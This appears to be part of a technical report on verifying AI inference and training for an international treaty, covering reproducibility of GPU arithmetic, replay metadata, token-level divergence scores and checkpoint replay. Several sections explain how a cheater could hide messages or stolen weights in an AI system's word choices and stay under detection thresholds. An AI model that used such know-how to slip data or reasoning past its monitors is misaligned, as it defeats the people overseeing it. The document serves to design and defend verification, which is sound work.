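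Most of the variation that users notice comes from batch size, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. With a single request, a kernel may split each sum into many small pieces to keep the whole chip busy, but 64 requests provide enough work that larger pieces are faster. The output looks random to users because they can't see how many other requests arrived at the same moment. The operator can see this, and the same batch size gives the same result every time.

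The third source of variation is intentional: chatbots usually pick each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A formula generates the random numbers from a seed, so the prover has to record the seed and the sampling settings to let others repeat the draws. The prover also shouldn't be free to choose the seed after seeing the request, because it could then try seeds until one produced an answer that carried a hidden message.

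### Do repeated runs match?

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this on unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running models, with no special settings for determinism. The tests used NVIDIA GPUs rented from two cloud providers and language models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in number formats from 16 bits down to 4. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared the probabilities that the models assigned to tokens and, in Transformers, some of the internal values too. When comparing generated answers across different conditions, Cankaya fed every run the same tokens, so that a difference in one token couldn't change the ones after it.

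Repeated runs gave exactly the same results when hardware, software, number format, batch size and division of work were held fixed. In one test, seven types of GPU each processed the same prompt ten times at each of three batch sizes, and the results for each GPU type and batch size were identical. Separate GPUs of the same type, hosted by different companies, also gave matching results. Three larger models gave identical probabilities in repeated runs, even with contexts of about 120,000 tokens.

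Some models with integer weights gave different results on repeated runs. Cankaya traced the variation in Kimi-K2-Thinking to the step that unpacks its 4-bit weights. Qwen3-8B in the compressed GPTQ format varied with vLLM's exllama kernel, whose source code contains atomic adds, but repeated exactly with the marlin kernel. An agreement could therefore require the prover to avoid such kernels, at least where a substitute exists.

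### What the prover has to record

Cankaya's list has five items, and only the last of them changes while a model is running.

**Chip model.** Inside a GPU, circuits called tensor cores multiply small blocks of matrices, and the order in which they add the products is built into the silicon. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four products: 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. An NVIDIA L40S returns 0, while an A100 returns 0.0020. If the chip model is missing or wrong, an honest computation can fail its check. Some false claims about the chip model will still pass, because the H100 and the H200 produced identical numbers in Cankaya's tests, although the H200 has more memory. If a treaty treats the two differently, someone has to inspect the chips. Naming only the chip's generation is not enough, because the A40 and the A100 both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation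 but produced different numbers.

The metadata must include the model's exact weights and number format. Operators often round a model's 16-bit weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, and this changed the numbers more than anything else Cankaya varied. If state A records the original model but serves a compressed copy, the replay fails, even if the cause was a clerical error. It also fails, for the same reason, if state A secretly substitutes a model that isn't on the approved list.

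**Division of work across chips.** A large model rarely fits on one chip. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication and add their partial results, so the number of chips affects the order of addition. In pipeline parallelism, each chip computes whole layers and passes its results on unchanged. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 as a pipeline on one, two and four A100s and got the same numbers each time, so replay can't expose a false claim about how many chips a pipeline used. The prover has to record how the work was divided separately for prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once, and decode, in which it generates the answer one token per pass.

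The metadata must include software and kernel versions, because the wrong kernel can make a replay inexact even when everything else matches. Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100. Switching between versions 11.8 and 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, because the newer library chose different kernels. On an L40 with a 256-token input, two kernel libraries produced different results for 71% of the values in one matrix multiplication, typically by one or two units in the last binary place.

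Exact replay requires the **batch size at every forward pass**, because in most of Cankaya's tests, adding requests to a batch changed the numbers for the first request, regardless of the added requests' content. During decode, however, neighboring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave the same result, and during prefill, batch size stopped mattering above roughly 4,000 tokens. These exceptions weaken one of the uses Cankaya sees for exact replay, revealing undeclared requests that share a batch with declared ones. A usage study by the model marketplace OpenRouter, which Cankaya cites, puts the average prompt at about 5,400 tokens. For prompts of that length, the prefill numbers may show no trace of an extra request, and the verifier would have to find it by accounting for chip time.

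Missing batch sizes are hard to reconstruct. According to the same study, the average answer is 600 tokens long, which means 600 decode passes. Even with only two candidate sizes per pass, a verifier that could check only the final result would face 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations. The prover also has to commit to the metadata when it commits to the traffic. Otherwise it could wait for a challenge and then search for values that happen to fit.

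The answer's text is weak evidence by itself, since slightly different computations often produce the same words. Cankaya therefore suggests that the prover also hash one set of internal values from late in the computation, such as the last layer's output at the last token. Almost any earlier numerical change would alter this hash, and the prover doesn't have to store the large intermediate results.

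### Prompt chunks, caches and neighboring requests

Besides varying the batch size, real servers split long prompts into chunks and cache intermediate results for text they have already processed, so that later requests can reuse them. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how such choices affect the computed values on an H200. It tested vLLM in its default mode and in a "batch-invariant" mode, which is supposed to give the same values at every batch size. The table shows how many pairs of results matched bit for bit when all runs used the same attention kernel.

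| What changed between the runs | Default mode, Llama 3.1 8B | Batch-invariant mode, Llama 3.1 8B | Batch-invariant mode, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 177 of 296 | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 |
| Splitting of the prompt | 49 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Prefill instead of decode | 53 of 384 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Reuse of cached text | 3 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Cankaya held these things fixed, so this is consistent with that work, but it suggests that a busy commercial server has to record more than five items. Cankaya notes that if a single pass mixes prefill and decode, the prover must also log which requests are in which stage and how long each one is. With caching, the record must also cover earlier passes. Suppose a chatbot's standing instructions enter the cache on Monday, in a batch of 30, and thousands of requests reuse them on Tuesday. To repeat one of Tuesday's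 requests exactly, the auditing environment needs a record of how the server computed the cached part on Monday. The manifest would need to link each request to the passes that filled its cache.

The batch-invariant mode can't simply replace the record, since it worked for Llama but failed for Gemma. A verifier could check a finished answer much faster by feeding it to the model all at once, but in default mode this rarely reproduces the original bits (see the prefill row), so these faster checks have to rely on statistical matching.

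Recording the size and shape of the batch is not always enough. Some systems convert numbers to 8-bit integers on the fly, using a scale that depends on the largest value in the whole batch, so a request's result depends on the contents of the other requests in the batch. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports changes of up to 0.03 from this effect in a model that turns text into vectors, compared with about 0.0000001 from batch size in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Repeating a request exactly on such a system requires rerunning its entire batch, which Cankaya also allows.

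The record is still small. A batch size fits in 4 bytes, so one running copy of a model that does 50 forward passes a second produces 4 × 50 × 86,400 bytes of records a day, or about 17 megabytes. A data center with 100,000 chips, running 12,500 copies on eight chips each, would produce about 79 terabytes a year, which fits on three of the 28-terabyte drives from the earlier storage estimate. Adding 4 bytes for each of 64 requests in every batch would raise this to about 180 drives, compared with the 45,000 needed to store the traffic itself.

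### Replay without the prover's chips

The simplest replay uses the same chip model as the original. But state B may not own such chips, or may not trust them to compute correctly. Cankaya tested whether a replay could use a different chip and allow for the difference, by repeating runs across A100s and H100s. A false statement about which of two 4-bit formats the prover had used produced a discrepancy more than 20 times the normal difference between the chips. A wrong attention kernel produced one 5 to 10 times the normal difference. The effect of a wrong batch size or number of tensor-parallel chips was indistinguishable from the normal difference.

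To get exact results without a GPU, Cankaya wrote an emulator that imitates every rounding step on ordinary processors. It lines up the products as a tensor core does, drops the same digits, and combines the blocks in the kernel's order. For functions such as exponentials, which NVIDIA's circuits approximate, Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the GPU and stored the outputs in a 4-gigabyte table. NVIDIA's standard math library, cuBLAS, is closed-source, so Cankaya cataloged which kernel it uses for each matrix shape and found that those kernels use only four patterns of addition.

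The emulator reproduced the computations of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. For the feed-forward blocks, which make up a large part of the model, its results exactly matched those of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when these GPUs used an open kernel library. For an attention block at 4,000 tokens, all 71 million compared values were identical. A complete pass through the model's 36 layers on an A100 also matched. The one remaining failure was on the H100 with very short inputs. At 100 tokens, cuBLAS used an undocumented kernel, and 37.9% of the values in one matrix multiplication differed. This mismatch did not occur at 250 tokens or more.

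This is good evidence that the rounding is predictable. The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models. However, Cankaya found no operation in one such design that would need new arithmetic. The experiments covered only NVIDIA hardware. A US-China agreement would have to cover Huawei's and Google's chips too, and somebody would have to characterize their arithmetic first.

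Badash and colleagues independently worked out the arithmetic of tensor cores. To find the order of addition, they gave the chip large numbers that cancel out, together with very small ones, and checked which small ones survived. If a group of canceling numbers didn't affect the result, the chip must have added that group first. They found that chips of the A100's generation add eight products to the running total and then eight more, while chips of the H100's generation add all 16 at once. Their simulator matched the chips on 100,000 random pairs of 16-by-16 matrices. But they compared it with their own test kernels and left attention and complete models to future work, so Cankaya's emulator covers more of what a replay needs.

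Hawkeye reports a measured running time, which Cankaya's paper lacks. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, or about 3 billion operations a second. At that speed, one request of 6,000 tokens to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take nearly five days. Cankaya estimates that emulation requires at least ten times as much processing as the plain computation, which would mean about 12 minutes for the same request on a large server processor. The server processor is much more powerful, but that explains only part of the 500-fold gap. Neither team had optimized its code, and Badash and colleagues suggest moving the simulation to GPUs, where it would use integer arithmetic. Until somebody measures a fast version, emulation looks better suited to settling disputes than to routine checks.

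### Finding the step where two machines disagree

Settling a dispute requires emulating only a small part of the computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a procedure for two computers that run the same program and get different answers. Both send a referee hashes of their intermediate results. The referee finds the first point where the hashes differ, then narrows the disagreement down to one operation, such as a single matrix multiplication. Both computers started that operation with the same inputs, so the referee only has to repeat it to see which is wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources that the full model needs. If A's and B's machines in the auditing environment produce different results, the emulator would have to reproduce only one operation, which might take under a minute.

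The procedure works only if honest machines always get the same result. Arun and colleagues use a software library called RepOps to make every machine add numbers in the same order, rather than recording each machine's order. RepOps computes different entries of a matrix in parallel but adds the products within each entry strictly one after another. Any chip that follows the standard rules for 32-bit arithmetic then gets the same result, so the prover has no chip-specific details to report.

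RepOps slows models down. On an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, inference took 58% longer and training 67% longer for a Llama model with 1 billion weights. On the 80-gigabyte version, inference took 98% longer for a model with 8 billion weights. The slowdown for a commercial operator would probably be larger, because these figures compare RepOps with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and operators normally use 16-bit or smaller formats on tensor cores, which can be ten times as fast. When Arun and colleagues described RepOps, it worked only on single GPUs.

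Batch-invariant kernels are a milder measure. They use the same order of addition for all batch sizes on one kind of chip, and estimates of the resulting slowdown vary widely. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that vLLM normally finished in 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56% when one of 11 requests in a batch needed deterministic output, because all 11 had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) traces most of the added delay to matrix multiplication and attention. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay with kernels tuned for the H100's generation, and the Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the kernels behind its V4 models. Qin and colleagues built an engine whose determinism they could partly prove mathematically. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons and generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant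 modes, though still more slowly than the default.

Much of this spread probably reflects how much work went into tuning the kernels. A company with its own kernel engineers may lose a few percent of its capacity, while one that relies on general-purpose software may lose a third or more. Cankaya prefers recording the metadata because it avoids this slowdown. It also preserves evidence, since a verifier can't detect a false batch size from the results if the prover's kernels give the same numbers at every batch size. For this reason, an agreement might even require kernels whose results depend on batch size.

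### Does exact replay freeze the whole software stack?

A commenter on the online version of Cankaya's system design objected that exact replay requires far more than the draft implies. Every layer has to be reproducible, including the math libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler's automatic tuning and each custom kernel, because a single exception breaks the match. Vendors don't publish much of this code, and any update can change the numbers without warning. The commenter argued that the prover would have to stop updating its software or keep testing it forever. Honest and forbidden work would both slow down, and serious users would move to chips that nobody monitors.

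Cankaya replied that inference is already normally deterministic, which anyone can check by running the same prompt twice under fixed conditions. In the experiments, only atomic adds with race conditions had broken determinism, and companies have their own reasons to avoid them, because reproducible numbers make training more stable. The commenter conceded the point for inference, calling it "less of a burden than I thought", but maintained that training is harder. Cankaya had also called inference and training verification "different beasts" and suggested starting with inference. Training uses additional kernels, some of which contain atomic adds.

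The concession seems right, though the worry about updates deserves a fuller answer than Cankaya gives. An update doesn't affect old records if the prover keeps a copy of every software version it has used and the replay machines have the same chips. The prover can also replay some of its own requests before putting a new version into service, to check whether the results match. Updates are a burden for the emulator because each new chip, and each library version that changes the order of addition, may need new modeling work, and some cuBLAS kernels have already proved hard to model. If a treaty relied on emulation alone, its replay software could permanently lag behind the prover's production software.

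### What the metadata reveals

Cankaya told the commenter that the order of addition requires "next to no disclosure of IP". This is plausible for cuBLAS, which every NVIDIA customer has, but less convincing for a company that writes its own kernels to run models more cheaply than its competitors. The replay machines need either those kernels or an exact description of how they add numbers, and either would be useful to a rival.

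Batch sizes reveal commercial information when added up. In the data center described above, an average batch of 40 at 50 passes a second would mean 2,000 tokens a second per copy, or about 2.2 trillion tokens a day across all 12,500 copies. Anyone with the full log and a public price list could estimate the company's revenue and see when demand rises and falls. The number format and the division of work show how many chips the company needs to serve its model, and so roughly what each answer costs to produce.

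The verifier doesn't have to see this metadata. The prover can keep it in the private version of the manifest, give the verifier only a hash of it (with a secret random number mixed in), and open individual entries inside the auditing environment when a challenge requires them. The chip model is harder to hide, since inspectors who check the cabling will be standing next to the servers. That may be a problem for a state that acquired some of its chips despite export controls.

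## Checking a computation that can be repeated only approximately

Sometimes the auditing environment can't repeat a computation exactly. The prover may have lost some of the batch sizes, or the only replay machines that both sides accept may contain different chips. Replaying an honest computation then gives slightly different numbers and, occasionally, a different word. The verifier has to decide how much difference to accept, and a prover who wants to cheat will try to stay just within that limit.

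### Scoring a token against the seed

For each position in an answer, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Many programs, including vLLM, then add a random number to each logit and pick the token with the highest total, which gives the same odds as drawing tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The seed determines the random numbers, so a verifier who knows the seed can add the same ones. Suppose the replay produces these values:

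| Candidate | Logit | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 5.00 | 0.38 | 5.38 |
| green | 4.50 | 0.90 | 5.40 |
| gray | 3.00 | −0.10 | 2.90 |

The replay selects "green". If the prover recorded "blue", the gap is only 0.02, which a rounding difference could easily explain. If the prover recorded "gray", the gap is 2.5, and rounding is a very unlikely explanation.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), short for "divergence from reference", uses this gap as a score for each token, capped so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate the average. Because the score tolerates small differences, the verifier can use the faster check, which feeds the whole recorded text to the model at once and has three to five times the throughput of normal generation. The verifier scores each token using the recorded text before it, so one mismatch doesn't invalidate the rest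 of the comparison.

Without the seed, a verifier could check only whether the text is about as surprising as the model's usual output. A cheater who serves a compressed copy of the model can evade this check by adjusting the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. In a test by Karvonen and colleagues, this adjustment made the seedless check little better than guessing, while the seed-based score still detected the compressed copy.

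### How many tokens DiFR needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 prompts. The honest runs used A100 or H200 chips, either alone or in groups of four. The researchers then changed one setting at a time.

A single token is weak evidence of whether a run was honest. Honest runs matched the replay on 95% to nearly 100% of tokens, but copies of the model with 4-bit weights still matched on 92% or 93%. Even runs with the wrong seed matched on 76% to 85%, because at most positions one token is much more probable than the others. The verifier therefore averages the scores over a batch of tokens and compares the average with a threshold set using honest runs.

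The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. A value of 1 means the score separates cheating from honest batches perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. The values cover only thresholds at which fewer than 1% of honest batches fail.

| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
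| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

One or two answers of average length are enough to detect 4-bit weights. Storing the attention cache (the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens) in 8 bits is a subtler change that takes about 17 answers to detect. Both figures allow a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a verifier who checked a million batches a day could get 10,000 false alarms, so a real system would need a stricter threshold and more tokens per batch.

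The score did not detect the temperature change because the honest runs came from a mix of chips, which widened the range of normal results. When the replay used the same hardware and software as the original run, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A simulated bug picked at random between the model's two most likely choices for 1% of tokens, which is close to what a hidden message would look like. On mixed hardware, the average score did not detect the bug, but a version that counted only the largest gaps detected it with 10,000 tokens.

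The prover can make the check far more sensitive by also recording a compressed form of the model's internal values. With this record, four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The compressed values stay close when the originals are close, unlike the hash that Cankaya suggests for exact replay. The verifier still needs the token scores to check that the model generated the text, because a cheater could write anything and then run the right model over it to get the compressed values.

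### Innocent causes and noisy software

A high score shows that something differs from the replay but does not identify the cause. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Two companies' results were consistent with what they advertised. Of the three that diverged more, two wrapped users' prompts in an older template, which probably explains much of the difference. Under a treaty, a missing line in the manifest could raise the score in the same way.

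*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* applies the score to models that an attacker has altered to misbehave only after compression to 4 bits, and it reports a related failure. The score also flags honest 4-bit copies as malicious, because the replay uses the uncompressed model. If an agreement allows compression, the verifier has to replay the compressed model that the prover declared.

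The prover also has a reason to make honest runs look noisy. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hugging Face's software diverged from vLLM about as much as an 8-bit attention cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest runs. State A might insist that such software is normal and should count as honest. If B agreed, the threshold would have to allow for that much divergence, and A could use the extra tolerance to cheat even when it ran other software. B should therefore want a short list of permitted hardware and software.

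### Hidden messages in ordinary answers

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, work out how much data an attacker who controls a server could smuggle out through its choice of words. They have the theft of a company's weights in mind, but the same analysis applies to a state that wants to get the results of secret work past the verifier. They describe the problem as a game:

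1. The attacker receives a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and the seed for the next answer.
2. The attacker writes an answer.
3. A checker who knows the seed inspects the answer, and the attacker loses if the checker flags it.
4. An accomplice outside receives the answer and wins by reconstructing all n bits.

A good checker rarely flags honest answers and gives the attacker a barely better chance than guessing, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In one version of the game, the accomplice also knows the seed. Treaty designers should assume this version, since a prover state could give its accomplice both the model and the seed.

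The limit that Rinberg and colleagues calculate holds however the attacker encodes the message. If the checker would accept four different tokens at some position, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and if it would accept only one, the position carries none. Adding up the bits for every position gives the most that an answer could hide.

They use two estimators to decide which tokens are acceptable, one for each common way of picking tokens. When the software adds random numbers to the logits, they estimate the chance that rounding errors would have given the recorded token the highest total. Other software draws a single number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range of probabilities contains it, as in the earlier example with "blue" and "green". For this method, they replace the drawn number with a narrow bell curve around it and measure how much of the curve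 falls within the recorded token's range. In the example, the draw of 0.61369 was so close to the boundary at 0.61370 that either word would be acceptable, whereas only "blue" would be acceptable with a draw of 0.3.

A stricter threshold accepts fewer tokens, which leaves less room for hidden data but flags more honest tokens. With the 30-billion-weight model, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score, so no threshold could have accepted them without also accepting very many others. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a check on the token's rank. A token with a bad score raises an alarm only if it also ranks outside the model's top candidates, for example the top eight. If it ranks within the top eight, they count it as a possible 3 bits of hidden data, since log₂ 8 = 3.

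The tests covered four models with 3 to 30 billion weights and used 500 prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method reduced the amount of data an attacker could hide in the output to less than 0.5% of what they could send by choosing every token freely. Stealing the model would therefore take more than 200 times as long. If a server sent out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take over 200 days instead of one.

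The paper reports the false-alarm rate at this setting inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the main text. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If false alarms were independent, an honest 500-token answer would trigger at least one about 5% of the time at a rate of 0.01%, and about 99% of the time at a rate of 1%.

The limit also holds only if the log of answers is complete, the attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will check, and the attacker can't choose the seed. Both parties could contribute to the seed, as they do to the random numbers in the gateway. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested speculative decoding, a common way to save time. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The prover would have to record which drafted tokens the large model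 accepted.

### Counting the bits a replay cannot predict

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, bases a whole verification system on a limit of this kind. When the verifier challenges a recorded output, the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The verifier then has to determine only how much information the mismatches could carry, not whether each one was innocent.

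Data compression shows why this works. To store the answer in as little space as possible, someone who already has the prompt, the model and the seed can rerun the model and store only the corrections. If the replay predicts every token, there is nothing to store. If the answer contains results of undeclared work, they can't come from the permitted computation, so they must be in the corrections. On average, the answer can therefore hide no more bits than the corrections need. A token to which the replay gives probability p needs log₂(1/p) bits.

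For example, suppose the replay's top-ranked token is correct 98% of the time and its second-ranked token is correct the other 2%. If the errors could be anywhere, the corrections need 0.98 × log₂(1/0.98) + 0.02 × log₂(1/0.02), or about 0.14 bits per token. Now suppose the replay identifies 2% of positions as ties between two tokens, and every other position has only one possible token. The corrections then need one bit for each tie, or 0.02 bits per token. Knowing where honest errors can occur cuts the hidden capacity by a factor of about seven.

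For the data center described earlier, whose 12,500 copies of a model produce about 2.2 trillion tokens a day, this gives:

| What the verifier can predict | Unexplained bits per token | Hidden data per day | Time to send a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (any of 200,000 tokens passes) | 17.6 | 4.8 terabytes | 5 hours |
| The model's probabilities, without the seed | 0.39 | 105 gigabytes | 10 days |
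| 98% of tokens, but not where the errors are | 0.14 | 38 gigabytes | 26 days |
| Everything except ties at 2% of positions | 0.02 | 5.4 gigabytes | 6 months |
| Every token | 0 | 0 | Never |

The 0.39 figure comes from the average surprise that Karvonen and colleagues measured in Qwen3-30B-A3B's text. Rinberg and colleagues' 0.5% limit equals about 0.09 bits per token, or 24 gigabytes a day in this data center.

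Six months may be long enough for stolen weights to lose much of their value. But 5.4 gigabytes is close to a billion words of plain text, which is more than enough to hold a forbidden model's answers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the acceptable share of hidden capacity at 0.01%. Even 0.02 bits per token is 0.11% of the maximum, 11 times that limit.

The workshop paper proposes three ways to repeat the computation without exposing secrets: on the prover's computers in an enclosure the verifier controls, on the verifier's computers in an enclosure the prover controls, or with zero-knowledge proofs. It reports no measurements.

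### Patient senders

A cheater with months to leak a model's weights can send them a little at a time, across many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested whether a verifier could catch such a cheater by combining evidence from many answers. In honest runs on four models, only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed on replay, but 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch.

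They first tried an alarm that went off at the first token to fail both the score check and the rank check of Rinberg and colleagues. It went off for at least 98% of honest sequences of 250 answers, but never for an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker used only tokens near the top of the model's list. This isn't a failure of Rinberg and colleagues' limit, since they left the choice of alarm rule to the user, but it shows that a low false-alarm rate per token is little help to a verifier who checks for months.

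The alternative from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues works like a series of bets against the prover's honesty. The verifier starts with one unit of money and, before each answer, bets that the answer will contain a mismatch with a wide gap. Honest runs determine the odds, so that the verifier can't expect to gain if the prover is honest. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 200 units is at most 1 in 200, however long the betting continues. Even with another 0.5% for the risk that the odds are wrong, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1% throughout monitoring.

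This method caught the attacker who did not know the seed every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can restrict the message to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. On Qwen3-32B, the method caught such an attacker sending 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it had not caught one sending 0.030 bits per token even after all 250 answers, because honest runs of that model already produced many wide gaps. In the example data center, 0.030 bits per token comes to 8 gigabytes a day.

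A treaty verifier would have far more than 250 answers to work with, and could set tighter odds than the experiment, which based them on only 125 honest answers per model. But the method assumes that the server was honest while those answers were collected, and in a treaty the prover runs the server. The current monitor described earlier has the same problem with its reference recording. One solution would be to run the declared software on separate machines that both sides watch.

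### Tolerances for single operations

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets tolerances for each operation inside the model instead of scoring the final tokens. One tolerance is the operation's worst-case rounding error, calculated from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. A chip that follows those rules cannot exceed it. The other is a typical range of error, measured on several types of GPU. For language models, this range is 100 to 1,000 times narrower than the worst-case bound.

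If a challenger reruns the model and gets a result outside the typical range, the two sides narrow the dispute to one operation. This works much as in Arun and colleagues' procedure, but doesn't require identical results. Calculating the worst-case error can then settle the dispute. If the result is within the worst-case error but outside the typical range, a committee reruns the operation and votes.

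Yao and colleagues attacked their own system by nudging intermediate values to change the model's output while staying within the tolerances. Up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the worst-case tolerances, but none succeeded against the measured tolerances, which also raised no false alarms. The system added 0.3% to the model's response time.

This method suits a market for computing better than a treaty, because its committee needs an honest majority, which two rival states can't provide by themselves, and because it assumes that the weights are public. The tests used 32-bit arithmetic, whereas commercial operators mostly use smaller formats with larger rounding errors. The attacks tested were meant to change the output, not to hide data in it. A change within every tolerance could still decide a near-tie between two tokens, which is enough to encode a hidden message. For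 rival states, the method would be most useful for finding the operation that caused a large discrepancy.

### When exact matching is needed

Approximate matching is enough to check whether the prover ran the declared model. A forbidden model or a heavily compressed copy leaves traces in every answer, and a verifier can usually detect it from a few thousand tokens, even on chips different from the prover's. Approximate matching also slows the theft of large files, and it may be the only option for hardware that nobody has learned to emulate.

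An approximate check isn't enough when a small amount of hidden data would do serious harm, or when the violation changes the numbers no more than the noise in an honest computation does. Cankaya's examples are messages hidden in outputs, undeclared changes to the software, and undeclared requests that share a batch with declared ones. The tests across A100s and H100s showed that the normal difference between two chips can completely hide a false batch size. More samples won't help if the cheater's results have the same distribution as honest ones.

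A verifier could reasonably use approximate scores for most checks and exact replay for a smaller number. It should choose at least some of the exact checks at random, rather than replaying only answers with suspicious scores, because a careful cheater's answers won't have suspicious scores. Any answer could then be chosen for exact replay, so the prover has to keep complete metadata for all of them.

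## Checking training runs

An inference request is easy to replay because it is largely independent of other requests. The replay machines need the finished model, the prompt and a small amount of metadata. In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so step 500,000 depends on all the steps before it.

In the earlier example, 10,000 chips train a model with 100 billion weights for a month. If the run takes a million steps, each step lasts about 2.6 seconds. Many copies of the model work in parallel on different parts of the training data. In every step, each copy computes its gradients, the adjustments to each weight that it calculates from its data. The copies then exchange gradients and add them up, so that all of them continue with the same new weights. One set of gradients takes up 200 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so each copy has to send about 600 gigabits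 a second. By comparison, the earlier data center with 12,500 copies of a model produces less than half a gigabit of text a second in total, not counting the packaging around each token.

A tap at the edge of the cluster would record little except training data going in and a finished model coming out, so the verifier also has to sample the links inside. In the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya compares this sampling to a panopticon, because the prover can't predict which link the verifier will record, or when.

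### Replaying a segment between two checkpoints

The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole month of training. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which contain everything needed to resume a run: the weights and, usually, two running averages for each weight. At 4 bytes per number, a checkpoint of the example model takes up 1.2 terabytes. A check of one segment could work like this:

1. Before the run, state A commits to the starting weights, the training program and the data, including their order.
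2. During the run, A saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and sends state B its hash.
3. Once B has the hashes, it picks a segment at random, say from step 412,300 to step 412,400.
4. A loads the first of these two checkpoints, the data for the 100 steps and the replay metadata into the auditing environment, where the machines check them against the commitments.
5. The machines run the 100 steps and hash the result. If the hash matches the one A sent for step 412,400, the segment is genuine.

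A smaller set of chips can do the replay by processing the copies' shares of the data one after another, as long as it adds up the gradients in the original order. The spacing of the checkpoints determines how much A has to store and how long each check takes:

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage for the whole run | Time to replay one segment on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 petabytes | 4 minutes |
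| 100 | 12 petabytes | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.2 petabytes | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 0.12 petabytes | 30 days |

A spacing of 100 steps looks practical. Twelve petabytes fit on about 430 of the hard drives from the earlier storage estimate, and those drives would cost just over €200,000.

### Keeping two training runs identical

The method grew out of research on proving who trained a model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues had the trainer save checkpoints and let a verifier repeat the training between them. Repeating a single step gave almost the same result as the original, but the randomness in training added up in proportion to the number of steps. A verifier who replays long segments therefore has to accept larger differences, which makes cheating easier.

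In 2023, Yonadav Shavit turned the idea into a proposal for verifying treaties. Software built into AI chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which training run produced them. Shavit also wanted governments to track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unmonitored stock. The recording software is the weak point for rival states because, unlike Cankaya's network taps, it requires each side to trust the other's chips or their maker.

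*Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (2024) deals with the accumulating differences. "Optimistic" means that a client accepts a trained model unless an auditor objects. The auditor repeats the training on a different type of GPU, and both the trainer and the auditor compute at higher precision than they need and then round. This removes most discrepancies, but not those that straddle a rounding boundary. If both round to two decimals, for example, the trainer's 0.61499 becomes 0.61 while the auditor's 0.61501 becomes 0.62. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The auditor should follow the log only where its own value is also close to the boundary, because otherwise the trainer could use false entries to steer the weights.

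If the two runs still differ, a binary search finds the first step in dispute. The parties compare hashes from the middle of the run. If these match, the disagreement started later, and if not, it started earlier, so each comparison halves the range left to search. For a million steps, 20 comparisons are enough. Arun and colleagues' procedure then searches within the disputed step until it reaches a single operation.

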